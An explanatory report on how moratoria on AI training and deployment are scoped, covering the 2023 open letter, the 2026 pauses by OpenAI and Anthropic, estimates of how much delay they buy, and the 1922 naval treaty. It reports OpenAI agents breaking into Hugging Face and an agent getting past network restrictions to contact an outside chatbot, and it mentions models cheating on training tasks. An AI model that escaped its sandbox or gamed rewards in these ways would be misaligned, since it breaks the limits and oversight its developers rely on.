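# What a Temporary Moratorium on AI Training or Deployment Covers

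## What a moratorium has to define

A moratorium suspends a named activity for a limited time or until someone meets a stated condition. In artificial intelligence, the activity is usually the training of new models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and sometimes the use of existing models. The best-known request for a moratorium came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. "AI moratorium" has also meant a proposed ten-year halt to US state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It has also meant local halts to data-center building, which Greenwood (2026) described in Boise and elsewhere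 in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Neither of these is a halt to work on models.

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no planned end. A cap lets the activity continue up to a fixed quantity, and a reduction requires the parties to cut what they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of bans, caps and reductions from arms control as precedents for a draft AI treaty. States have banned laser weapons designed to blind people. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and in 1991 they each agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

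An agreement can be both a moratorium, which is defined by time, and a cap or reduction, which is defined by quantity. For example, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cap the computing used in any one training run below the amount used to train some models already in use. The cap would stay in place until the danger has passed, potentially for decades.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, also distinguishes pausing from slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for a slower pace. In the same essay, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is a moratorium on that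 activity at that company, but not on AI development as a whole, and Anthropic itself continued smaller research.

### How developers make and change a model

A model consists of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the code that runs them. Pretraining is the first stage, and the longest and most expensive. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model can predict an enormous body of text or other data well. Post-training then changes the same weights. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a narrower set of data or tasks.

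A moratorium that halts only pretraining still allows post-training, and that gap has grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that improvements in ability increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training. It describes two such techniques, refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. Only refining changes the weights, so a ban on all training, including post-training, would still allow developers to run a finished model with more computing power.

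Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project dated August 2026, supports slowing American developers even if Chinese developers do not follow, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from. AI Futures Project also warns that distillation could reduce what a pause achieves at home, because companies could use their existing models to generate data during the halt and train on it afterward.

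A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the software around them, including the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, and the records it can search. Users may notice a large difference. Scher and colleagues exclude such methods, including prompting, from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

A moratorium also has to define which uses of a model it covers. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, which can include writing the code and running the experiments for later models. Public release gives outsiders access to the model. A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a halt to releases alone need not slow research at all.

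Proposals restrict different stages of this sequence. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of the researchers behind a plan for a "hardwired" pause described how factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run existing ones, so that training stops for perhaps ten years while use continues. One of AI Futures Project's options does roughly the reverse. Developers could keep training models, but would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting training, post-training and inference (the running of a finished model) as separate government capacities, because limits on training are much less useful once somebody has trained a dangerous system.

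### The parts of a clause

A clause that suspends some of this work has seven parts, though a legal text may scatter them over several articles and annexes.

| Part | What it settles | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Which work stops: pretraining, all training, internal deployment, release | Each developer stops the stage it can best spare and claims to have complied. |
| Object | Which models or developers the halt covers | Nobody knows whether a halt aimed at the largest systems also covers a hospital's image classifier. |
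| Measure | The quantity that sets the line, and its unit | Two parties can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is over the line. |
| Baseline | The date or measured state against which to judge a later change | A model that was half finished when the halt began can pass for old or for new. |
| Replacement rule | Whether a new system may take the place of a withdrawn one | A developer can exchange every model it has for a stronger one and point to an unchanged total. |
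| Exemptions | Which work may go on regardless | The halt stops safety tests and security repairs along with everything else. |
| End condition | The date or state of affairs that lifts the halt | The halt turns into a ban, or ends when the first party loses patience. |

A baseline for a moratorium is hard to set because models trained before it remain available. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) by mid-2025. Many of these have openly released weights that anyone can copy, so the drafters saw no feasible way to stop people from using them and restricted changes to them instead. Under their draft, any further training of a model older than the treaty counts as post-training, whatever its developer calls it, and may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Training a model from scratch may use up to 10²⁴ FLOP. A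 developer could therefore use ten times as much computing to train a new model as to revise an old one once, although the old model keeps all the training it already had.

Exemptions can fail if they are misjudged or exploited. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, some of them above the general limit, so their proposal depends heavily on that body's judgement. AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they were too easy to exploit, since most research probably involves both safety and capability.

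An exemption can also protect less than its drafters intended. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) analyses an example from the proposed halt to state AI laws. An amendment was supposed to spare laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists, but it exempted only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law aimed almost entirely at AI probably does place such a burden, so the condition would have cancelled the exemption.

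A moratorium can end on a set date or when a specified condition is met. A date is easy to check, but *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, an early Brookings critique of the 2023 letter, argues that when the six months run out, some people will want an extension, others will want the halt lifted, and others will want a different list of prohibited work.

A moratorium can instead end when a condition is met, which avoids that deadline but requires someone to judge whether the condition has been met. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which developers stop certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. Scher and colleagues suggest, among other conditions, a years-long record of success in alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.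 Anthropic's delay combines a date with a condition. It runs to January, but Amodei said he would extend it if progress on security did not satisfy him, so the company decides whether it has met its own condition.

### Three models under a halt on "new models"

Suppose a developer runs three models and accepts a halt on "new models" that doesn't define the term. The developer needs a scale to compare them, and AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Suppose model A scores 150, model B 145 and model C 135 (invented figures).

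During the halt, the developer retrains A, which now scores 152. It replaces B with D, a system trained from scratch that scores 158, and retires C, leaving two models in service.

| What one counts | At the start | Afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in service | 3 | 2 | A reduction of one |
| New models since the start | 0 | 1, if D alone is new | A breach |
| Highest score available | 150 | 158 | A rise of eight points |

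The developer can truthfully say that it has cut the number of its models by a third, a critic that it has broken the halt, and a customer that the best model on offer is better than before. The entire reduction came from retiring C, which didn't affect the highest score because C was the weakest of the three models.

The clause seems to call for the middle count, which is also the least settled. The developer may argue that D only replaces B, so there are no new models. Someone else may argue that retraining also made A a new model, which makes two. To settle the count, the moratorium has to define "new" with a rule for replacements and a test for when a changed model becomes a different one.

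The number of new models doesn't track ability either. If D instead scored 148 and the retraining of A only fixed a security flaw, leaving A's score at 150, the developer would still have introduced a new model, but the highest available score would not have changed. Someone who wants to keep AI ability at its current level would object to the original case but not this one, while a strict reading of "no new models" would rule out both.

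A moratorium meant to limit ability could set a maximum permitted score, but a developer learns a model's score only after training it. Scher and colleagues say that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but that nobody can confidently predict these beforehand. They instead limit the amount of computing, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

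### The objection that a size limit leaks

In its critique of the 2023 letter, Brookings had questioned the use of size as a substitute for power. The letter referred to more powerful systems, and Brookings assumed that a government would have to turn this into a size threshold. It asked what the threshold would be, which metric would express it, who would measure it, and whether anyone could word a size-based moratorium without loopholes that made it easy to circumvent. It also asked whether the halt would cover only the training of large systems or extend to related technologies, since advances there could let a developer reach the same power with a smaller model or a shorter training run. Brookings posed these as questions and gave no worked example of a loophole, but it concluded that a national halt would be "easily circumvented".

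Later estimates support the worry about related technologies. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid a repeat of the training behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the trend held, a developer could reach the same ability within the limit after roughly fifteen months. A single invention can have a larger effect than a year of this trend. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold.

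So a fixed limit on size is not enough on its own. Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, though they grant that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on their plan and also restricts research, including work on distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites and so makes it harder to find. These restrictions answer Brookings, but they extend a halt that began as a limit on very large training runs to people who may never start one.

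Some of the loopholes come from wording. Article IV of the draft treaty limits each training run, so a developer might retrain an old model several times in a row and keep every run just under 10²³ FLOP. To guard against this, the draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, but runs below that threshold need no approval.

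## Which work AI pauses have stopped and which they have let continue

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several halts, each of which stopped part of the company's own work on models and let the rest continue. The table compares them with the 2023 open letter, which called for an industry-wide halt that did not happen.

| Halt | Work stopped | Work outside its terms | Length and end |
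|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 (a request) | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Use of existing models; training up to GPT-4's level | At least six months |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Service to customers | Until OpenAI cleared each workload |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Pretraining; training of other models | Two weeks |
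| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until OpenAI had more evidence of alignment; it restarted the run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Reinforcement learning in other environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Less capable models; use without tools | No date; until OpenAI had closed a security gap and tested its controls again |
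| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Post-training and smaller research | At least six weeks, longer if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model for capability research | Safety work with that model; capability research with older ones | 14 days after training each such model |

### The 2023 letter and what followed

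The Future of Life Institute published its letter in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. The six-month pause it proposed would not have restricted the use of GPT-4. Developers with weaker models could have kept training until they caught up, so OpenAI would have had to stop first. The signatories wrote that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general, and they wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols.

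None of the leading laboratories stopped. Three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he thought a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought the models were well worth studying and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

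Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. A month earlier, AI Futures Project had used "pacing" in a stricter sense, to mean moderating when a jurisdiction develops AIs above a specified level of capability. A company could satisfy Amodei's definition with safety checks that ran alongside training and never delayed it, but those checks would do nothing to satisfy AI Futures Project's definition.

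*Coordinated Pausing* came out in September 2023, just as the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended. It proposes that a developer pause when its model fails tests and that other developers stop related research once notified, whereas the letter asked for an immediate halt. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 resemble the first half of this scheme, since OpenAI stopped after something went wrong there, but no rule required other developers to stop too.

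### OpenAI in July and August 2026

In July 2026, during a test, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused "frontier model inference in research clusters" for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This first pause covered running models, not training them. OpenAI later introduced a more restricted way to execute code and assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume.

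On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reprints the wording, which limits the pause to two weeks of reinforcement learning on the company's "latest models intended for deployment". The pause did not cover pretraining, older models, or any experimental models not intended for deployment. OpenAI could have pretrained an entirely new model during those two weeks without breaking its own terms.

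OpenAI treated its largest planned run separately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was keeping that run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the models' behavior, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Some training therefore had to continue to produce the evidence that would end the hold. OpenAI later wrote that it restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, but it had published no standard for how much evidence would be enough.

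OpenAI further restricted work on Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its own risk framework. Help Net Security reports that some Astra training already met the stricter security standards, but a significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which shortened the interruption to that work but did not exempt it from being paused.

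News reports differed on what OpenAI had stopped. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) wrote that OpenAI was pausing "frontier training efforts", which sounds much broader than the company's wording. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, based on The Guardian's reporting, described a two-week pause in testing. tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, reported that the pause covered training and not inference. This was true for customers, but OpenAI had stopped some inference in its own research clusters.

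The Insider also reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the slowdown began or when the company would return to its normal pace. Without a start date, outsiders cannot check whether a two-week pause lasted two weeks. According to tbreak, the Cambridge academic Gina Neff, who directs a centre on technology and democracy, described the announcement as "the case for safety by press release". She questioned whether safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily can work if no government oversees them.

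OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for much shorter pauses. Automated monitors raise an alert when a model seems to be crossing a security boundary, and staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). For models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, Help Net Security says the requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it covers.

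### The September pause and how it ended

An incident on 20 September tested the new rule. An OpenAI agent was training to find obscure information without internet access. It probed the network restrictions, eventually reached an outside chatbot, and sent it a simple question about France, then 18 requests for help with its task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shut-off failed and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

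OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It isn't clear what "with tool-use" modifies. If it applies only to "inference", OpenAI stopped all training of those models, including pretraining. If it applies to the whole list, OpenAI stopped only training in which a model uses tools, and pretraining could continue because a model learning to predict text doesn't use any.

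NDTV Profit took the first reading and reported a pause in "training, evaluation and tool-based operations". The second reading fits the reason for the pause better, because the fault was in the controls on network access and a model without tools has no obvious way to reach the network. The phrase "defined broadly" widens what counts as a tool but doesn't settle which reading is correct. OpenAI also didn't list its "most capable models" in the statement, so readers can't tell which models the pause covered.

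The pause was to last until OpenAI had both "validated that the gap is resolved" and carried out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The statement gave no outsider a role in confirming either step. Testing whether a capable agent can still get out may also require running a capable agent with tools, which the pause forbids. A more careful clause would have exempted the tests needed to lift the pause.

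The end of this pause is much less well documented than its beginning. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentioned it on 30 November in one line, as a delay to training in September, and gave no restart date. The past tense suggests that training had resumed by then, but the article doesn't show whether OpenAI had met both conditions, or whether it lifted the pause all at once or workload by workload, as it had in the summer.

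### Anthropic's environments and its delayed pretraining

Anthropic's first halt of the year was narrower. In a post of 31 August, it announced that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated setting with a scored task, such as breaking into a copy of a computer network. Pausing some environments stops the model from practising those tasks, but it can go on learning in all the others.

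The six-week delay announced on 30 November applies to a different stage, the pretraining of the next flagship model. Amodei said no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

Some of what Anthropic did during the pause went beyond its stated terms. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Those transfers presumably slowed some capability research that the company had not formally paused. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive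 models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It separately held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and the general release of some new ones.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by a software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The commentary also supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October, a month before the essay, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the critic accepts that there was some delay, but outsiders have only the company's word for how long it is.

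Product releases also continued. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. These releases are consistent with a delay to pretraining, since the company had trained the models earlier, but customers would have had trouble noticing that any work had stopped.

### How the waiting period works

On the same day, Anthropic adopted a rule requiring it to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The rule, described in The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, exempts alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and the company may lengthen the period.

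The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei would also like Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. According to the proposal, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, this wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. During that time, no developer could use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable.

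Suppose a developer finishes training such a model on 1 March. Under Anthropic's rule, it can use the model to work on the next generation from 15 March. Under the proposed law, it would have to wait until a date between 30 April and 30 May. Its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, and the rule as Anthropic described it doesn't prevent the developer from selling the new model to customers on 1 March.

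The two versions have different triggers. "Advances the frontier" could refer to the best model in the industry or the best at Anthropic. Under the first reading, a model that improved on its predecessor but was less capable than a competitor's would not require a wait. "Significantly greater capabilities" is hard to apply because developers often improve a model in small steps, none of which may be significant by itself. A law would have to specify whether to compare each version with the one before it or with the last version that went through a wait. It would also have to define when training ends, since the 14 days start only then and post-training can go on for months.

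Safety work is exempt because the pause is meant to give developers time for it, and they can't find out whether a new model deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment without running it. Amodei also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or malicious AI. If the newest model is the best at finding security holes, a wait without the exemption would keep it from the company's own defenders for two weeks, or three months under the proposed law. A thief who had stolen a copy could use it at once.

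### Telling capability work from safety work

Anthropic's rule separates the two kinds of work by their aim, barring research "aimed at" improving later models. In some cases the aim is easy to identify. Asking the new model to look for holes in the company's firewall is security work, and asking it for a faster way to train the next model is capability work.

Some of the safety measures Anthropic lists are harder to classify. Mathur reports that the company is strengthening its reinforcement-learning environments and its pretraining data to improve alignment. Suppose the new model finds a thousand training tasks in which an earlier model earned points by cheating, and engineers repair them. The next model should cheat less, but it may also become better at the tasks, because it now earns points only for real solutions. Someone who wanted this work done during the 14 days could honestly call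 it safety work, since that is its aim, even though it may also make the model more capable.

A stricter rule could bar any use that makes a later model more capable, whatever its purpose. But nobody knows the effect of a piece of research before doing it, and the rule would also bar the repaired tasks and much other useful alignment work. Another rule could exempt a fixed list of activities, such as testing the new model, monitoring it and repairing security holes, and pause everything else. Checking whether work is on a list is easier than checking its intention, but the list would go out of date and would hold up safety research that nobody had thought to include.

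Even a perfect line between permitted and prohibited uses of the new model would let it indirectly help capability research a little. If the new model takes over the monitoring work that ten engineers used to do, they can spend the fortnight on capability research with the old model.

Tech Trenches focuses on the fact that Anthropic decides which work stops and which continues. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could make that judgment, but Tech Trenches finds nothing in it about anyone checking the 14 days, logging which jobs used the new model or publishing the log. Such a log would be a fairly modest requirement. It would record each job that used the model and the stated reason for it, and an outsider could then examine a sample.

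Anthropic has outsiders who might do this. In September Amodei committed the company to evaluators with access much like an employee's, and in that essay he called them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public would still depend on METR's summary.

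### How much delay the pauses buy

AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how long these measures postpone dangerous AI. Its computer model of AI progress projects when AI systems will reach certain milestones, and Lifland reports how those dates change under different restrictions. One milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that is as good at AI research as the best humans and would fully automate it. The other milestone, which comes later, is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar jobs.

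| Measure | Automated AI research arrives later by | Automated white-collar work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days.

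These figures are all medians. Lifland says the ones for the longer wait are highly uncertain and come from wide distributions, so the real delay could be much larger or smaller. That calculation is also based on the generous assumption that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. A law that covered only "significantly greater capabilities" would presumably cause less delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, but he doesn't expect the error to be large. He also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so a finding that milder measures achieve little supports his own proposal.

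The loss of 2 or 3 days in pretraining is about what one would expect if research had gone 5 to 7 percent slower for those six weeks (42 days) and then returned to its usual speed.

This is partly because a run that starts late can use better methods. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that at historic rates of progress, a developer planning a training run longer than 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) would do better to wait and start with improved chips and software. The same progress helps a developer who has to wait. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, six weeks of progress cuts it by about 12 percent. A run that would have taken 90 days then takes 79, so the developer recovers 11 of the 42 days it waited.

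Anthropic can use the remaining month to improve existing models through post-training and to run smaller experiments. The delayed model is also only one of several leading to either milestone.

A waiting period works differently because it applies again to every new model. In an invented example, much simpler than the Project's model, a developer uses each generation of models to help build the next. For the first two weeks of each generation, its researchers have to use an older model, which makes them half as productive as they would be with the new one. The developer loses one week of progress per generation, so it is two weeks behind after two generations and four weeks behind after four. More distant milestones are therefore delayed longer, as they are in the Project's estimates.

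### Why scope can matter more than length

The waiting-period estimates assume that developers repeat the 14-day wait, for years if necessary, whereas Anthropic delays its pretraining run by six weeks only once. The estimates therefore don't show that one 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay, and a single wait might achieve almost nothing. Lifland states the assumption of repeated waits when making the comparison, but a headline could easily omit it.

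The pretraining estimate is better evidence about scope, because it allows a comparison between pauses of the same length. If Anthropic had stopped all its research and training for 42 days, its progress would have been delayed by about 42 days. It stopped only pretraining, and the estimated delay is 2 to 3 days. By these figures, the choice of what to stop changed the delay by a factor of 14 to 21, far more than any plausible extension of the date would have. At the same rate, Anthropic would have to pause pretraining for between one and a half and two and a half years to delay its progress by 42 days.

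WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches adds that the range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If that is right, the company would be working at about 1.2 times its former pace without AI. No waiting period would slow it that much, since researchers keep the older models, but a wait does restrict the use of AI behind most of the recent speed-up, while a pretraining delay mostly doesn't.

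Pretraining is nevertheless easier for outsiders to pause. Caputo (2025) explains that scaling it up takes enormous amounts of computing and energy, which regulators can track. They can also predict roughly what a new model will be able to do from the known relation between a run's size and its results. An inspector can see far less of a company's use of its own model for research. Pausing that use would slow progress more but is harder to verify, so the missing log of the 14 days is a more serious gap than the missing calendar for January.

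Days of postponed capability are arguably the wrong measure of Anthropic's delay, which the company said was meant to better protect its weights and improve alignment. If the 18,000 repairs make the next model harder to steal, the delay has achieved much of its purpose even if the model arrives only three days late. Amodei also measures the sacrifice differently, by comparing six weeks with a lead of a few months over other companies. A company can lose much of its lead in a pause that hardly changes when anyone reaches a dangerous level of AI.

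This reflects a disagreement about how much time safety needs. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei as believing that "operational excellence", with moderate caution, can bring the risks down to an acceptable level. On that view, it makes sense to judge a pause by the repairs made during it. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so he considers a measure that adds only days or weeks inadequate, however well the company uses them, though he values the 14-day rule as practice for a longer one.

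A pause's scope also affects which developers it slows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares limits on what companies may use in research with rules that make them withhold finished models from the public. It doesn't count the second as pacing, because developers' abilities keep growing internally. Withholding models could still slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models after their release. ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. A six-month hold on releases might therefore leave them without new American models to learn from for roughly six months.

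## Replacement by timetable: the naval building holiday of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted battleship building for ten years and set out, ship by ship, how it would resume, so each government knew in advance when it could replace an old ship with a new one. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty at the end of a conference that had opened on 12 November 1921. It dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers.

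### The limits and the timetable

Each power could keep only the capital ships on an agreed list, and any new one had to be a replacement. The British Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) sets out the limits on replacements. No replacement could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches in calibre (the width of the barrel), and each power's total tonnage was also limited.

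| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Limit on replacement tonnage | Ships of 35,000 tons within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 5 |

Every tonnage total is an exact multiple of the largest permitted ship. If the United States built to the limit, its fleet would shrink from 18 ships to 15, but its tonnage would rise by about 5 percent because the average ship would be a quarter larger.

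A capital ship had to be 20 years past completion before a new one could replace it, though the builder could lay the new ship's keel once the old ship was 17. Whatever the old ship's age, work on replacements could not start until ten years after the conference opened. But Britain could build two ships during the halt, and France and Italy could each begin new ones in 1927 and 1929.

The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, weapons and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. A naval architect can calculate this weight before building starts, much as an AI developer can estimate the computing a training run will need. Ships already complete kept the displacement ratings their own navies had given them, so the figures for old and new ships were not strictly comparable.

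### One ship through the table

The treaty's tables set a year for scrapping each old ship and identified each replacement, not yet designed, by a letter. The American battleship Mississippi, completed in 1917, was due for scrapping in 1938. Under the 17-year rule, work on its replacement could have begun in 1934. The table scheduled that replacement, ship J, to be laid down in 1935 and completed in 1938, so the navy would have exchanged a 32,000-ton ship for one of up to 35,000 tons.

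The US Navy would have had to start disarming Mississippi no later than the day it completed J. Within six months of that day, it would have had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, range-finders and wireless. It would also have had to remove or destroy either the main engines or both the side armour and the conning tower, the armoured post from which officers steered in battle. Within eighteen months of J's completion, it would have had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a gunnery target. Each navy could keep only one target ship at a time.

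The drafters also foresaw that a navy might keep both ships by leaving the new one unfinished. If J ran late, the navy still had to begin disarming Mississippi within four years of laying J's keel. If a ship was lost by accident, the treaty allowed the navy to replace it immediately.

The tables also divide each fleet into "pre-Jutland" and "post-Jutland" ships, named for the 1916 battle. The American figures go from 17 pre-Jutland ships and one post-Jutland ship at the start to 15 ships in 1942, all post-Jutland. The treaty therefore postponed modernization but set a schedule for replacing the entire fleet with modern ships.

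### Exceptions for named ships

The treaty exempted several ships by name from its general rules. Britain kept the battlecruiser Hood, which at 41,200 tons was well above the limit for any new ship. Britain could also finish armour changes to Renown that it had started and suspended.

The most expensive exception arose because Japan insisted on keeping the battleship Mutsu. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had first proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan each keep one recently completed ship, and Mutsu would have been Japan's second. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, this led to deadlock on 30 November 1921, and the eventual settlement allowed five more battleships than Hughes had first proposed. Japan kept Mutsu, the United States completed two ships already under construction, and Britain was allowed to build two that it had not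 yet begun.

When Britain completed its two new ships of 35,000 tons each, it had to scrap four older ones totalling 91,500 tons. The United States had to scrap two older ships of 20,000 tons each in exchange for its own additions. The exchange reduced Britain's tonnage and increased America's, but it gave both countries newer and more powerful ships. Britain then had 558,950 tons to America's 525,850, and under the treaty's tables the two would not be equal until 1942.

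### What a navy could change on an old ship

With replacements at least a decade away, a navy's best chance of improving its battle fleet was to rebuild the ships it had. The treaty limited this too, allowing navies to reconstruct retained capital ships and aircraft carriers only to provide "means of defense against air and submarine attack" (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*).

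For that purpose a navy could thicken the deck against bombs or fit bulges, which are hollow compartments along the hull that absorb a torpedo's blast. These additions could increase a ship's displacement by no more than 3,000 tons, about 9 percent for a ship like Mississippi. The clause barred changes to the side armour and to the "calibre, number or general type of mounting" of the main guns. France and Italy, whose fleets were much weaker, could add armour and fit larger guns.

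Under the purpose test, a navy couldn't use its 3,000 tons for thicker side armour, which protects against the shells of other battleships. The weight limit also kept it from adding unlimited deck armour on the grounds that deck armour was defensive.

The US Navy also used the refit allowance to justify two overweight aircraft carriers. The treaty's scrapping list includes the unfinished battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga, but a separate article let each power convert two ships due for scrapping into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, 6,000 tons above the normal carrier limit. Both ships exceeded 33,000 tons after conversion. The navy argued that the refit clause allowed each ship another 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack, and it continued to list them at 33,000 tons.

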